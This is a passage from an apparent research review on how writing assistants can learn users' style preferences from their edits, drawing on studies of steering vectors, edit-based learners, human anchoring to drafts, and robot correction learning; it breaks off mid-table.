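In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested vectors for 36 stylistic preferences, most of them from PLUME, on two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They knew the preferences in advance and generated texts with and without each one. Their study therefore shows how well a known preference can be applied, but not whether a user's edits would yield a usable vector.

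Formal tone, informal tone and bullet points were among the preferences that worked best in both models, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the worst. The strength of a vector, α, was also hard to set, because a large value can make the text incoherent. Subbiah and colleagues tuned α on short questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking, and many vectors then had much less effect on emails and especially on summaries.

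The user who wrote to Ana may want an email that is both short and informal, which would take two vectors. Every method Subbiah and colleagues tried for combining two vectors lowered the average expression of the traits by at least 15 points out of 100. With four vectors, most methods produced texts that showed no sign of the preferences or went against them. Prompting can handle four preferences at once, at least in PLUME, where the true preferences came in sets of four and a model given them in its prompt scored 1.83 out of 2.

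### Separating style from content

CIPHER infers only preferences about style and formatting, so it should ignore the move from Tuesday to Thursday. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation explicit. Its system helps people organise a series of academic talks by planning whom to contact, drafting the emails and tracking the replies. The organiser can edit both the plans and the drafts.

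After a user edits an email, GPT-4o first checks whether the change concerns format or style. The system learns nothing from changes to content, such as a specific date. For format and style changes, GPT-4o writes a short record of what the user changed and at what stage of the work. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not infer motives" and the example of a user who replaced "Best regards," with "Thanks," when first writing to a speaker called Jack.

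For the email to Dr Lee, the record might show that the user replaced "Dear Dr Lee" with "Hi Ana" and cut the opening pleasantry when asking for a meeting. This generalizes much less than "casual and conversational" would, but the model that writes the next email still has to interpret it. That model is prompted to reuse earlier style edits where appropriate and to "be smart" about whether the recipient is the right person for them. When writing to Professor Okafor, it still has to guess whether "Hi Ana" reflected a habit or a friendship, but it can at least use the original change, which CIPHER would have reduced to a phrase.

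A single word or number can also involve both style and content. In Long and colleagues' walkthrough, an organiser changes how a date is written and adds that an adviser recommended the speaker. The next draft uses the new date format but should not repeat the recommendation, which might be false for the next speaker. But some content changes express a lasting preference. If the user always moves meetings from Tuesday to Thursday because they teach on Tuesdays, the rule for email edits discards a useful preference.

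DoubleAgents has other ways to learn such things. It records edits to its plans separately, including changes to content. It also keeps a list of policies in plain language, which the organiser can read and rewrite. When a speaker asks to give the talk by video and no policy covers this, the system asks the organiser what to do and turns the answer into a new policy, so the rule doesn't have to be inferred from an edit.

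Ten people used the system on two consecutive days with simulated speakers. Their rating of the effort fell from 3.2 to 1.9 out of 7 (p = 0.054), and one said they had edited less the second time because the drafts had picked up their style. Two organisers also used it for three real events. These studies tested the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much the records of edits contributed. Long and colleagues measured how well the system chose policies and spotted unusual requests, but not how reliably GPT-4o distinguished style from content.

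### A sentence in place of a weight

Users can read and correct a preference written in words, for example by changing "casual and conversational" to "casual with friends". An engineer can interpret the robot's weight of −0.4 on tilt, but the person holding the coffee cup would not know what to do with it. Gao and colleagues present this ability to read and correct descriptions as a main advantage of their approach, although none of their experiments let anyone correct one. *Promptile* (2026) describes a system that lets users make such corrections. It suggests stored preferences as fragments for new prompts and records whether the user accepts, rejects or rewrites them. It keeps the user's wording for similar occasions and is less likely to suggest a fragment where the user has often rejected it.

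A description can also include features that no designer listed. CIPHER, for example, produced "second-person narrative" without being given it as an option. DPO can learn unlisted features too, but it doesn't produce a description that the user can read.

Words are much less precise than weights. From its weights on length and formality, the assistant in the earlier example could calculate whether a slightly longer but less formal email would score higher. "Brief and casual" doesn't specify how to trade length against formality, so the writing model has to make that tradeoff anew each time. The phrase doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is either, since one hurried edit and fifty consistent ones can produce the same words. CIPHER also has no guarantee comparable to the coactive learning theorem.

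A wrong description may even be more convincing because it is easy to read. "Prefers brief emails" sounds like a finding about the user, but it is a language model's guess at why two texts differ. A user who checks it may well agree, because they do like brief emails, and not notice that they actually made the edit because Ana is a friend.

Even when a preference is described accurately, a model has to recognize where it applies. The benchmark in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) prompts a model to decide, for each stored preference, whether to ignore it, take it into account or let it dominate the answer. In the letter of condolence mentioned earlier, the model should ignore a preference for casual openings.

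The writing model may also fail to follow a description that is both true and relevant. In Gao and colleagues' test, the simulated user changed 33 tokens per summary even when GPT-4 had the exact preference in its prompt. In Gröner and Chiou's study, GPT-4o compared a draft with a participant's edited version and correctly noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but later summaries did not get any shorter. The note gave no lengths, so the model had no target. "Keep summaries under 80 words" would have been clearer, but the model would have had to choose the number itself.

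## How reliable are edits as evidence?

People edit in a hurry, keep phrases they would never have chosen, and overlook mistakes. A learner that relies only on their edits will pick up some of these errors, whether it trains a model or writes a description such as "prefers brief emails". How much harm the errors do depends largely on whether they consistently skew in the same direction.

### Errors that more data can and cannot fix

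Suppose a user has a weight of −0.1 per word, and each edit gives the learner an estimate of that weight with a typical error of 0.5 in either direction. Averaging 100 edits cuts the typical error to 0.05, and averaging 10,000 cuts it to 0.005. Now suppose every edit also overstates the user's preference for short text by 0.1 per word. The average then settles at −0.2, and further edits only narrow the estimate around that wrong number. Statisticians call this constant part of the error *bias*.

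Random errors do some harm too. In the email to Ana, the gap in scores was 1.3, so the edited version should win 79% of the time. If slips and haste reverse 30% of such pairs, the edited version wins only 61% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry learner infers a gap of 0.47. It underestimates how much the user cares but still ranks the two emails correctly. This may be why CoRLL coped with so many wrong labels, since its simulated expert had no particular reason to err in one direction, whereas real users often have such a reason.

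### The pull of the draft

The earlier evidence of anchoring came from a simulated user who kept an assistant's questions in a text about hot dogs. Baumler and colleagues tested how far real people can depart from a draft when they try. They recruited 100 people and analysed the results of 81. Each participant chose six tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology letter. Participants wrote some of these texts alone. For the others, they listed the details they wanted to include, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the list into a draft of about 150 words, and they edited the draft for at least two minutes to make it sound like themselves.

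Baumler and colleagues measured style with a model that turns texts into vectors, so that texts by the same author end up close together. The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the writer's own unassisted texts, after editing versus before | 0.55 |
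| Similarity to AI-written texts, after editing versus before | −0.41 |
| Edited text's similarity to the writer's own texts versus AI-written texts | −1.43 |
| Similarity between different people's texts, edited versus unassisted | 1.42 |
| Writers' ratings of how well the text captured their style, edited versus unassisted | 0.01 |

Editing moved the drafts towards the writer's style, but they stayed much closer to the model's. Even so, the writers rated the edited texts as true to their style as the ones they had written alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.17 to 0.19, so any difference is probably small.

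Editing moved the drafts more towards the editor's own style than towards other participants' styles (g = 0.56), so people were not just making them sound generically human. One participant changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another changed "assistance" to "help". Some cut flowery phrases, while others added clichés. A method that compares the draft with the edited version can learn from such changes.

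The problem is that SFT also teaches the model what people left alone. Pooling many users doesn't help, because they all started from drafts with the same patterns. In this study, people's edited texts resembled other people's edited texts more than their own unassisted writing (g = 1.14). A developer who looked only at the edited texts might mistake this similarity for shared taste.

Whether anchoring counts as bias depends on what the learner is meant to produce. Users stop editing well before the text reads as if they had written it alone, but they may stop in about the right place if the aim is a text they are happy to send. The ratings support the second view, and so does the finding that 58 of the 81 people said they would rather edit a draft than write alone in future.

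But the ratings are not very reliable. They correlated only weakly with measured similarity (r = 0.24), and Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may look for well-known signs of AI writing, such as dashes or the word "delve", and miss others. A friend who knows the writer well might notice more. On the other hand, the style model may pick up on features that writers don't care about. It also compared texts written for different tasks, such as a eulogy and wedding vows, which probably made the edited texts look less like the writer's own than they were. And because the details were invented and nobody received the letters, people may have taken less care than they would with a real apology.

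### Cutting is easier than adding

Because deleting is easier than typing, a learner can mistake a user's wish to save effort for a preference for brevity. We can calculate the size of this bias from the balance equation that Misra and colleagues assume, although they don't report this result.

Let effort reduce the chance of each edit by a factor of exp(−e), where e is the effort of getting from one text to the other. The ratio in the balance equation, which otherwise depends only on how good the two texts are, becomes

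q(y′ | y) / q(y | y′) = [π*(y′) / π*(y)] × exp(e(y′→y) − e(y→y′))

If both directions take the same effort, the last factor is 1. Users then make fewer edits, but the ratio between the two kinds of edit stays the same, so the learner still reaches the right answer, but more slowly.

If adding a word takes effort a and deleting one takes less effort, d, the factors no longer cancel. For two texts that differ by n words, the learner overestimates the shorter text's score advantage by n(a − d). An extra weight of −(a − d) per word in the user's objective would produce exactly the same edits, so the learner can't tell from edits alone whether the user dislikes typing or dislikes long emails.

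Suppose an email is equally good with or without "I hope this finds you well", and the model includes the phrase in half its drafts. The table shows how often three users would delete the phrase when it is there and add it when it isn't.

| User | Deletes it | Adds it | Inferred probability that the shorter email is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits freely | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Finds all editing a chore | 5% | 5% | 0.50 |
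| Finds adding harder than deleting | 20% | 2% | 0.91 |

For the last user, 1,000 drafts produce 100 deletions and 10 additions. The learner infers a score gap of 2.3, or a weight of −0.38 for each of the six words. The true weight is zero. 100,000 drafts produce 10,000 deletions and 1,000 additions, and the inferred weight is still −0.38.

Learning from edit distance has the same problem. The last user changes an average of 1.2 words in drafts with the phrase and 0.12 words in drafts without it, so a cost function would rate drafts with the phrase ten times worse.

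The effort penalty in the robot's observation model is harmless because it depends only on the distance between the two paths, so raising the mug by 10 cm is penalized as much as lowering it by 10 cm. But people's pushes can also be consistently off in one direction. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted a cup of coffee carried closer to the table and didn't care how close it came to their body. This person's corrections varied at random around the ideal push, but also tended to pull the cup towards the person. As a result, the robot at first learned a preference about distance from the body that the person didn't have.

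The simulated person then had to make further corrections to undo this. They could because they corrected the robot whenever it strayed too far from the path they wanted, whatever the cause. An email user can similarly add words when drafts get too short, but they avoid adding words. If the assistant keeps learning, its drafts should get shorter until the user minds the missing words more than the extra typing. The drafts would settle at a length that the user finds slightly too short but doesn't bother to fix.

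The size of the effect in practice is an open question. Some of Baumler and colleagues' participants added passages in their own style instead of reworking the draft, so people do add text when they care about the result. Cutting may be much more common when the stakes are lower.

### Simulated users don't get tired

Gröner and Chiou ran the same kind of experiment with a simulated user and then with people, and found a good deal of cutting. In the simulation, GPT-4o summarised 20 short Wikipedia articles, then played a user who edited the summaries for one of four audiences, such as young children watching television or busy executives. Gröner and Chiou compared two simple ways of learning from edits with no learning. One showed the model the last five pairs of draft and edited summary, and the other kept a running list of inferred preferences. Both did better than no learning after a single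 edit, and neither improved noticeably after that.

In the experiment with people, Gröner and Chiou used ten of the articles and two audiences, children and managers. They recruited 76 people, of whom 64 finished. They excluded 18 who took less than five minutes, which wasn't enough time to read the instructions and the summaries. They excluded another 16 who made no changes to the first summary, because they assumed it always needed some. That left 30 people across the three methods. A less strict filter led to much the same conclusions.

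With people, drafts made from past pairs improved no more than drafts made without learning, and neither improvement was significant. The running list did improve significantly (p = 0.003), but only eight people used it, and all of them appeared to have cut sentences with little or no rewording. The method also made people wait longer for each summary, which may have driven away the more careful ones. Gröner and Chiou therefore distrust this result and conclude that neither method helped, the opposite of what the simulation suggested.

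The edited summaries for children also differed in length, averaging 157.3 tokens for the simulated user and 87.6 for people. Yet the people's versions were harder to read, scoring 63.6 on a standard scale of reading ease, compared with 76.8 for the simulated user's. We would expect this if people edited by cutting, which shortens a text but leaves the difficult words in the remaining sentences. A learner could easily conclude that these people wanted short summaries, when they had been told to aim for simple words and an exciting story.

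Edit distance was also weakly related to what people thought of a draft. Participants rated each summary from 0 to 100 before editing it. They tended to edit lower-rated summaries more, but the correlation was only −0.32, so the ratings explain about a tenth of the variation in edit distance. Presumably, some people disliked a summary but changed little, while others thoroughly edited one they thought was decent. This is a problem for methods that try to minimize edit distance.

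The study was small, excluded more than half of those who finished, and used simplified methods with a model that is now old. Participants edited for an assigned audience and were told not to take too long. The results therefore don't establish that learning from edits fails with real users, but they do show that success with simulated users is weak evidence that it will work with real ones. Most of the comparisons in the previous two sections rest on simulated users. Misra and colleagues, for instance, leave a study with people to future work.

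Their "weak" user acts on only some preferences at a time, but isn't more likely to act on the easy ones. A hurried person probably would be, acting on "brief" by deleting two sentences and ignoring "second-person narrative" because it means rewriting every line. The weak user therefore tests whether a method can cope with incomplete edits, but not with edits that consistently leave out the preferences that take more work.

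Roboticists have run into the same problem. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The participants took over when the robot had made no progress for a while, even if its latest action was no worse than usual. Researchers often simulate people who instead take over as soon as the robot chooses a poor action. The participants' corrections were also well short of ideal, and sometimes followed a different strategy from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right.

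Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a simulated person who steps in when progress stalls and corrects the robot imperfectly. They ranked six learning algorithms by how well each did with this simulated person, and the ranking exactly matched the one from real people. The ranking from the older kind of simulation matched less well. The evidence is limited to six algorithms and eight people, and the researchers tuned the simulation on data from real people. Still, it suggests that a simulated user who would rather cut than rewrite, with habits fitted to real editing records, would be a harder and more useful test of methods that learn from edits.

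### What does an untouched draft mean?

Gröner and Chiou took an unchanged first summary as a sign that the person wasn't trying, whereas CIPHER would have treated it as a good summary. Misra and colleagues call an unchanged draft an *empty edit*, and their training methods treat it differently. SFT trains the model on the draft as if the user had written it. With DPO, the model learns nothing from the draft, because the two texts are identical and their scores cancel. The method that learns from edit distance gives the draft a zero, the best possible score.

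An untouched draft may also contain a mistake that the user missed. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited (Epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

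Suppose doctors leave 40% of faulty drafts untouched. If they also leave every sound draft untouched, about 10% of the untouched drafts contain an error, compared with 22% of all drafts. Leaving a draft untouched is then useful evidence that it is correct, though far from proof. But if doctors reword half the sound drafts for style, that 10% rises to 19%, and leaving a draft untouched is almost no evidence that it is correct.

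Some errors are also easier to miss than others. *For the record*, a review of tools that draft clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. This could add to the bias that comes from deletion being easy. Users remove unwanted text but may never think of what is missing, which would make incomplete drafts look better than they are.

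Doctors may send drafts unedited less often in everyday work than in Biro and colleagues' simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live trials, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. A learner might also mistake an unused draft for a rejected one. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. Many drafts went unused simply because nobody replied to the message, since the AI drafted a reply to every message and 80% of the messages never received a reply of any kind.

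Robotics offers a more careful way to learn from silence. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, assume that a person who watches a robot without stepping in finds its behaviour good enough, which is a weaker claim than calling it ideal. Their robot learns a cost for each action in each situation, and the person's behaviour places three kinds of limit on it:

- While the person leaves the robot alone, the cost of its actions should be below a threshold.
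- Just before the person takes over, the cost should be above the threshold.
- While the person is in control, the action they choose should cost less than the alternatives.

Spencer and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to take a sharp right turn. They compared it with HG-DAgger, a method that learns only from the moments when the person is driving. Lower jerkiness means smoother steering.

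| Method | Steps driven by the person before the car stopped crashing | Total steps | Final jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from silence and takeovers | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Learning from takeovers only | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| The person driving | – | – | 0.0114 |

When the car learned only from takeovers, it learned to avoid crashes sooner, but it weaved because most of its examples were of a person swerving away from a wall. The stretches in which the person didn't intervene showed it what ordinary, acceptable driving looks like. Untouched drafts could help a writing assistant for the same reason. If it learns only from drafts that people fixed, it may keep changing things that were fine.

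The method depends on a supervisor who is alert and consistent. Spencer and colleagues used one expert driver, told to step in as consistently as possible, and left a study with ordinary users for later. People in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study waited until progress had stalled before stepping in, so the method would have counted some poor actions as good enough. Spencer and colleagues allow for this to some extent by marking the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. But if a user sends an email unchanged, there is no later takeover to suggest that something went wrong earlier.

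What a lack of correction means may also depend on what people have come to expect. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each watched a robot arm place coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times, and corrected it when they saw fit. For half of them, the arm would have succeeded on its own in 25% of the trials, and for the other half in 75%. The paper reports that people missed fewer of the better robot's mistakes, although the researchers had expected people to trust it and so miss more.

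| | 25% robot | 75% robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of uncorrected trials that were failures, as reported | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| The same share, calculated from the first two rows | 26% | 1% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and are more lenient with a clumsy one. But the last two rows are inconsistent. In 64 trials, the weaker robot would fail 48 times. If people missed 11.3% of those failures, about 5 of the 21 uncorrected trials would be failures, far more than the reported 4.1%. The figures would roughly agree if the two groups' labels had been swapped in the first three rows. That would mean people missed more of the better robot's mistakes, as the researchers had expected.

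The paper advises designers to trust a lack of corrections less when a robot is highly competent. The first two rows don't support this advice. Whether or not the labels are right, a larger share of the better robot's uncorrected trials were successes, because it made fewer mistakes for people to miss. The same should hold for writing assistants, at least if users don't become much less attentive as the drafts improve.

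Wang and colleagues also varied how clearly the arm's movement showed where it was heading. This made no significant difference to how accurately people judged whether to step in, but the study had only ten people in each condition and could have missed a modest effect. Some mistakes in an email are also easier to notice than others. The user can spot "Dear Dr Lee" at a glance, but has to check a calendar to find out that Tuesday is taken.

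Wang and colleagues could count missed corrections because they had planned which trials would fail. Biro and colleagues likewise knew which drafts contained errors. A writing assistant's log doesn't record which drafts contain errors, so its developer can't tell from the log alone how many unedited drafts were good. The developer would have to ask users to reread a sample of the emails they had sent unchanged, and some users won't reread those carefully either.

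## How can a learner tell which change the user meant?

Even when a user reads every draft carefully, a learner may not be able to tell which change the user meant, because most edits change several things at once. The edited message to Ana is shorter than the draft, less formal, and about a different day. Roboticists face the same problem when people push a robot to correct it, and they have tried several ways to work out which change a person intended. Most of these methods have some counterpart for text, but researchers have tested few of those counterparts.

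### One feature at a time

The simplest remedy is to assume that a person means to change only one feature at a time. The *one-at-a-time* rule, from Losey and colleagues, therefore changes only the weight of the feature that moved most. In the earlier coffee-cup example, a push lowered the cup by 0.3 on the height scale and accidentally tipped it by 0.1, and the all-at-once rule changed both weights. Under the one-at-a-time rule, the weight on height still falls to −0.3, but the weight on tilt stays at −0.5.

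This rule is a shortcut for a more careful calculation. Suppose the person wants to change the weight of feature i. If the robot changed that weight slightly and replanned, the features of its path would shift in some direction, J_i. A person who wanted this change and pushed perfectly would shift the features in the same direction. Real pushes only come close, so Losey and colleagues assume that

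P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|)

where ΔΦ is the difference in features between the intended path and the plan. The robot picks the feature that makes the observed difference most probable. But finding J_i in the middle of a push is too slow, so they also assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The most probable target is then the feature that changed most. The robot chooses again at every time step, so a person can still correct the height first and the tilt a moment later.

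Losey and colleagues tried both rules on the simulated person who tended to accidentally pull the cup towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps with the all-at-once rule and 3.56 with the one-at-a-time rule. The rules gave the same result when the simulated person pushed perfectly.

They then asked 12 people to correct a real robot arm. In one task, the robot carried a cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants knew how each version of the robot learned, but nobody told them to correct one thing at a time.

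| Outcome | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Cup angle after learning | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Cup height after learning | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |

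The one-at-a-time rule protected the angle when it was already right, but the robot got the height wrong in the task where height was the only problem. Losey and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. Perhaps the angle sometimes changed more than the height, and the rule then discarded the evidence about height. The choice of rule made no significant difference to how hard or how long people pushed. Participants felt that the one-at-a-time robot understood their corrections better (p = 0.031) and left them with less to undo (p < 0.01), though they knew which version they were using.

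In the email to Ana, the user's edit lowered length by 0.5 and formality by 0.6 on the scales used earlier. The one-at-a-time rule therefore changes only the weight on formality, to −0.30, and leaves the weight on length at zero. Of the four candidate emails to Professor Okafor, the long chatty one and the short chatty one now tie at −0.06. If the user was trying to save Ana's time, the assistant has wrongly learned to prefer less formal emails and has failed to learn to prefer shorter ones.

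The result also depends on the arbitrary scale chosen for each feature. If the designers had measured length on a scale where it fell by 0.7, the rule would have updated length and ignored formality. Losey and colleagues scale their features to be equally sensitive, but there is no agreed way to do this for length and tone.

The more careful calculation might suit text better, because a writing assistant has time to do it. The assistant could ask the language model for one rewrite that is shorter and another that is less formal, then check which is closer to the user's edit. Suppose shortening the draft lowers length by 0.6 and formality by 0.5, because the pleasantries are cut first, while making it less formal lowers formality by 0.6 and doesn't change length. The product J_i · ΔΦ is then 0.60 for length and 0.36 for formality. The assistant would conclude that the user wanted a shorter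 email, even though the edit changed formality more than length.

Both versions of the rule assume that users change one property at a time, and writers do seem to work somewhat like this. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022) cites older research on writing which found that people revise in several passes because they can't attend to every demand of a text at once. But saved versions mostly don't show these passes separately. The paper's 31,631 revisions of Wikipedia articles, news stories and scientific abstracts contained about six separate changes each on average, and only about a fifth of the documents had a second revision. In one abstract, a single revision to two sentences fixed grammar, improved the flow, made a phrase clearer and added information.

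A learner could instead apply the rule to each small change within an edit. Replacing "Dear Dr Lee" with "Hi Ana" mostly affects formality, while deleting "I hope this finds you well" removes a quarter of the draft's words. The weights on formality and length would then both move, and the result would be much like that of the all-at-once update. The rule helps most with side effects, such as a cup that tips when someone pushes it down. In text, the side effects come from the language itself, since shortening a sentence often makes it blunter whether or not the writer wants that.

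Splitting an edit into separate changes can also be difficult. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on why people revise, gives the example of a writer who replaces "went on to conduct" with "performed". Ideally, a program would record that the writer deleted "went on to" and replaced "conduct" with "performed". The usual string-matching method instead finds one long deletion and an unrelated insertion. The opposite problem is deciding which neighbouring small changes belong together. *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units* (2026) tests whether language models do this better than simple rules about the structure of the text.

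Nobody seems to have tested the one-at-a-time rule on edited text. In the closest evidence, CH-Wang and colleagues found that pairs of neighbouring revisions did not work significantly better than pairs of first and last versions.

### Several corrections together

A correction can look wrong until the next one arrives. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards a wet part of a table, and a person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the dry side squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. A robot that treats each push as independent takes the first as evidence that the person doesn't care about the bag.

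Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence. Each push bends the path left by the previous one. For a candidate objective θ, a sequence of K pushes has the score

D(θ) = Σ α^(K−t) R(ξ_t; θ) − γ Σ ‖a_t‖²

where ξ_t is the path after push t, R is its reward and a_t is the force applied. The constant α, between 0 and 1, gives earlier paths less influence, and γ penalises effort. The robot then compares this score with D*(θ), the highest score that any sequence of K pushes could have achieved under the same objective. The probability of the sequence is approximately exp(D − D*).

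This comparison solves the problem of the squeezed bag. If the person cares about the bag's shape, the first push lowers D. But even the best possible sequence of pushes has to distort the bag a little, so D* is lower too, and the robot doesn't count the distortion as evidence against that objective. Finding D* takes a long search over when and how to push, so the robot does it beforehand for a small set of candidate objectives.

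Nine people corrected the arms five times each, and the robot had to identify their assigned objective from three candidates. It was right 82% of the time when it used the whole sequence of pushes, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated each push independently, which is no better than guessing. In a browser version with 15 other people, the final path was about as informative as the sequence when there was one robot to correct, but much less informative when there were two.

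The record of an edit usually resembles the final path, because it contains the draft and the finished text but none of the steps between them. Missing those steps may matter less for text than it did with two arms, because a writer can go back and change any word before pressing send. With two arms, people could never get everything right at once, so even the final path was a compromise. Correcting a single robot is probably the closer comparison, and there the final result was enough.

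The intermediate steps can still show how far a user wants a change to go. Suppose the user replaces "Dear Dr Lee" with "Hey Ana", then changes that to "Hi Ana". They wanted a less formal greeting, but "Hey" was too informal. Similarly, if someone cuts an email to five words and then adds six back, five was too few. The draft and final version alone don't show either limit, which is one reason the perceptron with negative weights would send "Paper?" to a professor.

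The perceptron could not use these steps even if it had them. Its updates add up the feature differences from one version to the next, and everything in between cancels:

[φ(y₁) − φ(y₀)] + [φ(y₂) − φ(y₁)] = φ(y₂) − φ(y₀)

The total is the same as for the first and last versions alone. A Bradley-Terry learner could get more information by treating the final text as better than each version the user abandoned. It would need to skip unfinished versions, such as "Hi A", because the user never considered and rejected them.

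GitHub's success with recorded editing sessions, described earlier, suggests that the intermediate steps of an edit are worth keeping. But predicting a programmer's next change is a different task from working out what someone prefers. For prose, Lan and colleagues note that researchers often model each edit in isolation, and they list studying revision as a process among the field's open problems.

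### What the moment of intervention adds

The timing of a correction can also help explain it. Suppose a robot arm could be carrying a block to any of several holes, and the person grabs the arm just as it turns away from the red one. The red hole is then more likely to be the goal, even before the person has moved the arm. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict when people would intervene, given the robot's path and a possible goal. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each goal from the time at which the person intervened.

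Timing improved the robot's first guess only when the researchers left out corrections that began in the last tenth of the movement. When they included those corrections, adding timing made the guess worse than using only where the person grabbed the arm and which way they started to pull. Timing added little at the end of a correction because people usually let go of the arm close to the goal.

Wang and Fitzgerald used recordings of the same 120 people, so their paper is not an independent check. They compared each corrected path with the rest of the robot's plan in two ways, as a whole and at 30 matching points. They measured the gap between the inferred and true goals by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Averaged over 30 training runs, the gap was 0.703 for the whole-path pairs and 0.073 for the pointwise pairs. Averaging over a whole path can hide the places where the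 person's correction mattered.

The researchers also made pairs from the moments before the correction, assuming that each moment was worse than the last until the person stepped in. On their own, these pairs gave 0.159 for the goal, and combining them with the pointwise pairs did not significantly improve how well the goal was found. They were mainly useful for predicting how soon a person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds compared with 1.18 for the pointwise pairs. The researchers also trained their models using the true goals, which a writing assistant would not have.

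In an email, comparing matching points would mean comparing matching sentences, which is easy when the user has reworded a few sentences and hard when they have merged or reordered them. The timing of an edit is less like the timing of a push, because the draft is already complete when the user first sees it. But the order of the changes may be useful. If someone goes straight to "Tuesday" and only then returns to the greeting, the day was probably their reason for editing and the rest was tidying up. If they start at the top and work down, the order probably just reflects how people read.

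The pace of typing is harder to interpret. A long pause before replacing "delighted" might mean that the user was searching for the right word, or that they were interrupted. Several quick deletions in a row might show strong dislike or haste. A developer could test whether such clues predict what users change in their next email, but many users would reasonably object to the test because it would have to record everything they type, including words they decided not to send.

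### Keep the behaviour, change the situation

FERRET, Ngui and colleagues' method in which people rearrange the scene, avoids much of this ambiguity. The robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain why the motion has become acceptable.

The model that learned to avoid the laptop, and not the cup beside it, takes as input the gripper's position relative to every object at each moment. Moving the laptop 10 cm to the left therefore has the same effect on the input as moving the gripper 10 cm to the right. Two other models, which had to learn these relative positions instead of receiving them as input, avoided too wide an area around the laptop.

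FERRET can also learn that a preference applies only under certain conditions. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop when it carried an open cup but not when it carried a closed one. The researchers supplied motions in which an open cup moved away from the laptop, and an equal number of "no preference" motions with a closed cup. The learned score should not change during the "no preference" motions. An older method that ignores whether a cup is open learned the same preference for both cups. Two of the FERRET models came close to zero error for the closed cup.

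A preference for informality that applies only to friends has the same structure. An assistant could test for it by keeping the user's text and changing the recipient. It might show "Hi, can we meet Thursday at 3 about the budget?" and ask whether the user would send this to Professor Okafor. A "no" would suggest that the user chose the greeting for Ana, and a "yes" that they use it out of habit. The wording is the same for both recipients, so the answer can't be about length or the choice of day. The assistant could also keep the recipient and change the email's purpose, in case the user is informal about meetings but careful when asking for favours.

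Ngui and colleagues have not yet tested whether people would think to move the laptop or would just grab the arm. The user's task is easier in the email version, because the assistant makes the change and the user only has to react. But the user is judging an email they don't need to send. Ghafouri and colleagues worry that paid annotators may form an opinion only when asked for one, and the same could happen here.

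An easier option is to wait for the situation to change by itself. If the user invites Ana to a budget meeting this week and a stranger to a similar one next week, the assistant can compare the two edits. It learns from real decisions without asking the user anything, but it may have to wait a long time for two requests that differ only in the recipient, and in the meantime a stranger may receive a draft that starts with "Hi".

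### Ask about the doubtful feature

A robot can also ask directly. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. Someone who concentrates on keeping a mug upright may move it past the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance or wasn't thinking about it.

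Their method uses this variation to decide what to ask about. If a feature is nearly constant across demonstrations, the person was probably controlling it, but if it varies a lot, the robot has learned little about it. The amount of variation that counts as a lot depends on the feature, so Merker and colleagues first simulate people who care about various combinations of features and record how much each feature varies when the simulated person cares about it and when they don't. The robot compares the real demonstrations with these records to infer which set of features the person most likely neglected. When the scene also contained irrelevant objects, such as a fork, a language model first removed the features that few people would care about.

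The robot then names the doubtful feature, with a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. It gives that feature the most weight when learning from the new demonstrations, but little weight when learning from the original ones, where it relies on the other features. In simulation, this nearly always worked better than asking about randomly chosen features.

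In a study with a physical robot arm, 12 people gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. The robot named the feature, performed the task as it had learned it so far, or only asked for more demonstrations. The table shows how much the learned objective's performance changed, on a scale where the difference between the worst and best paths is 1.

| Before the extra demonstrations | Change in performance | Mental and physical workload (0–100) | People who preferred it |
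|---|---|---|---|
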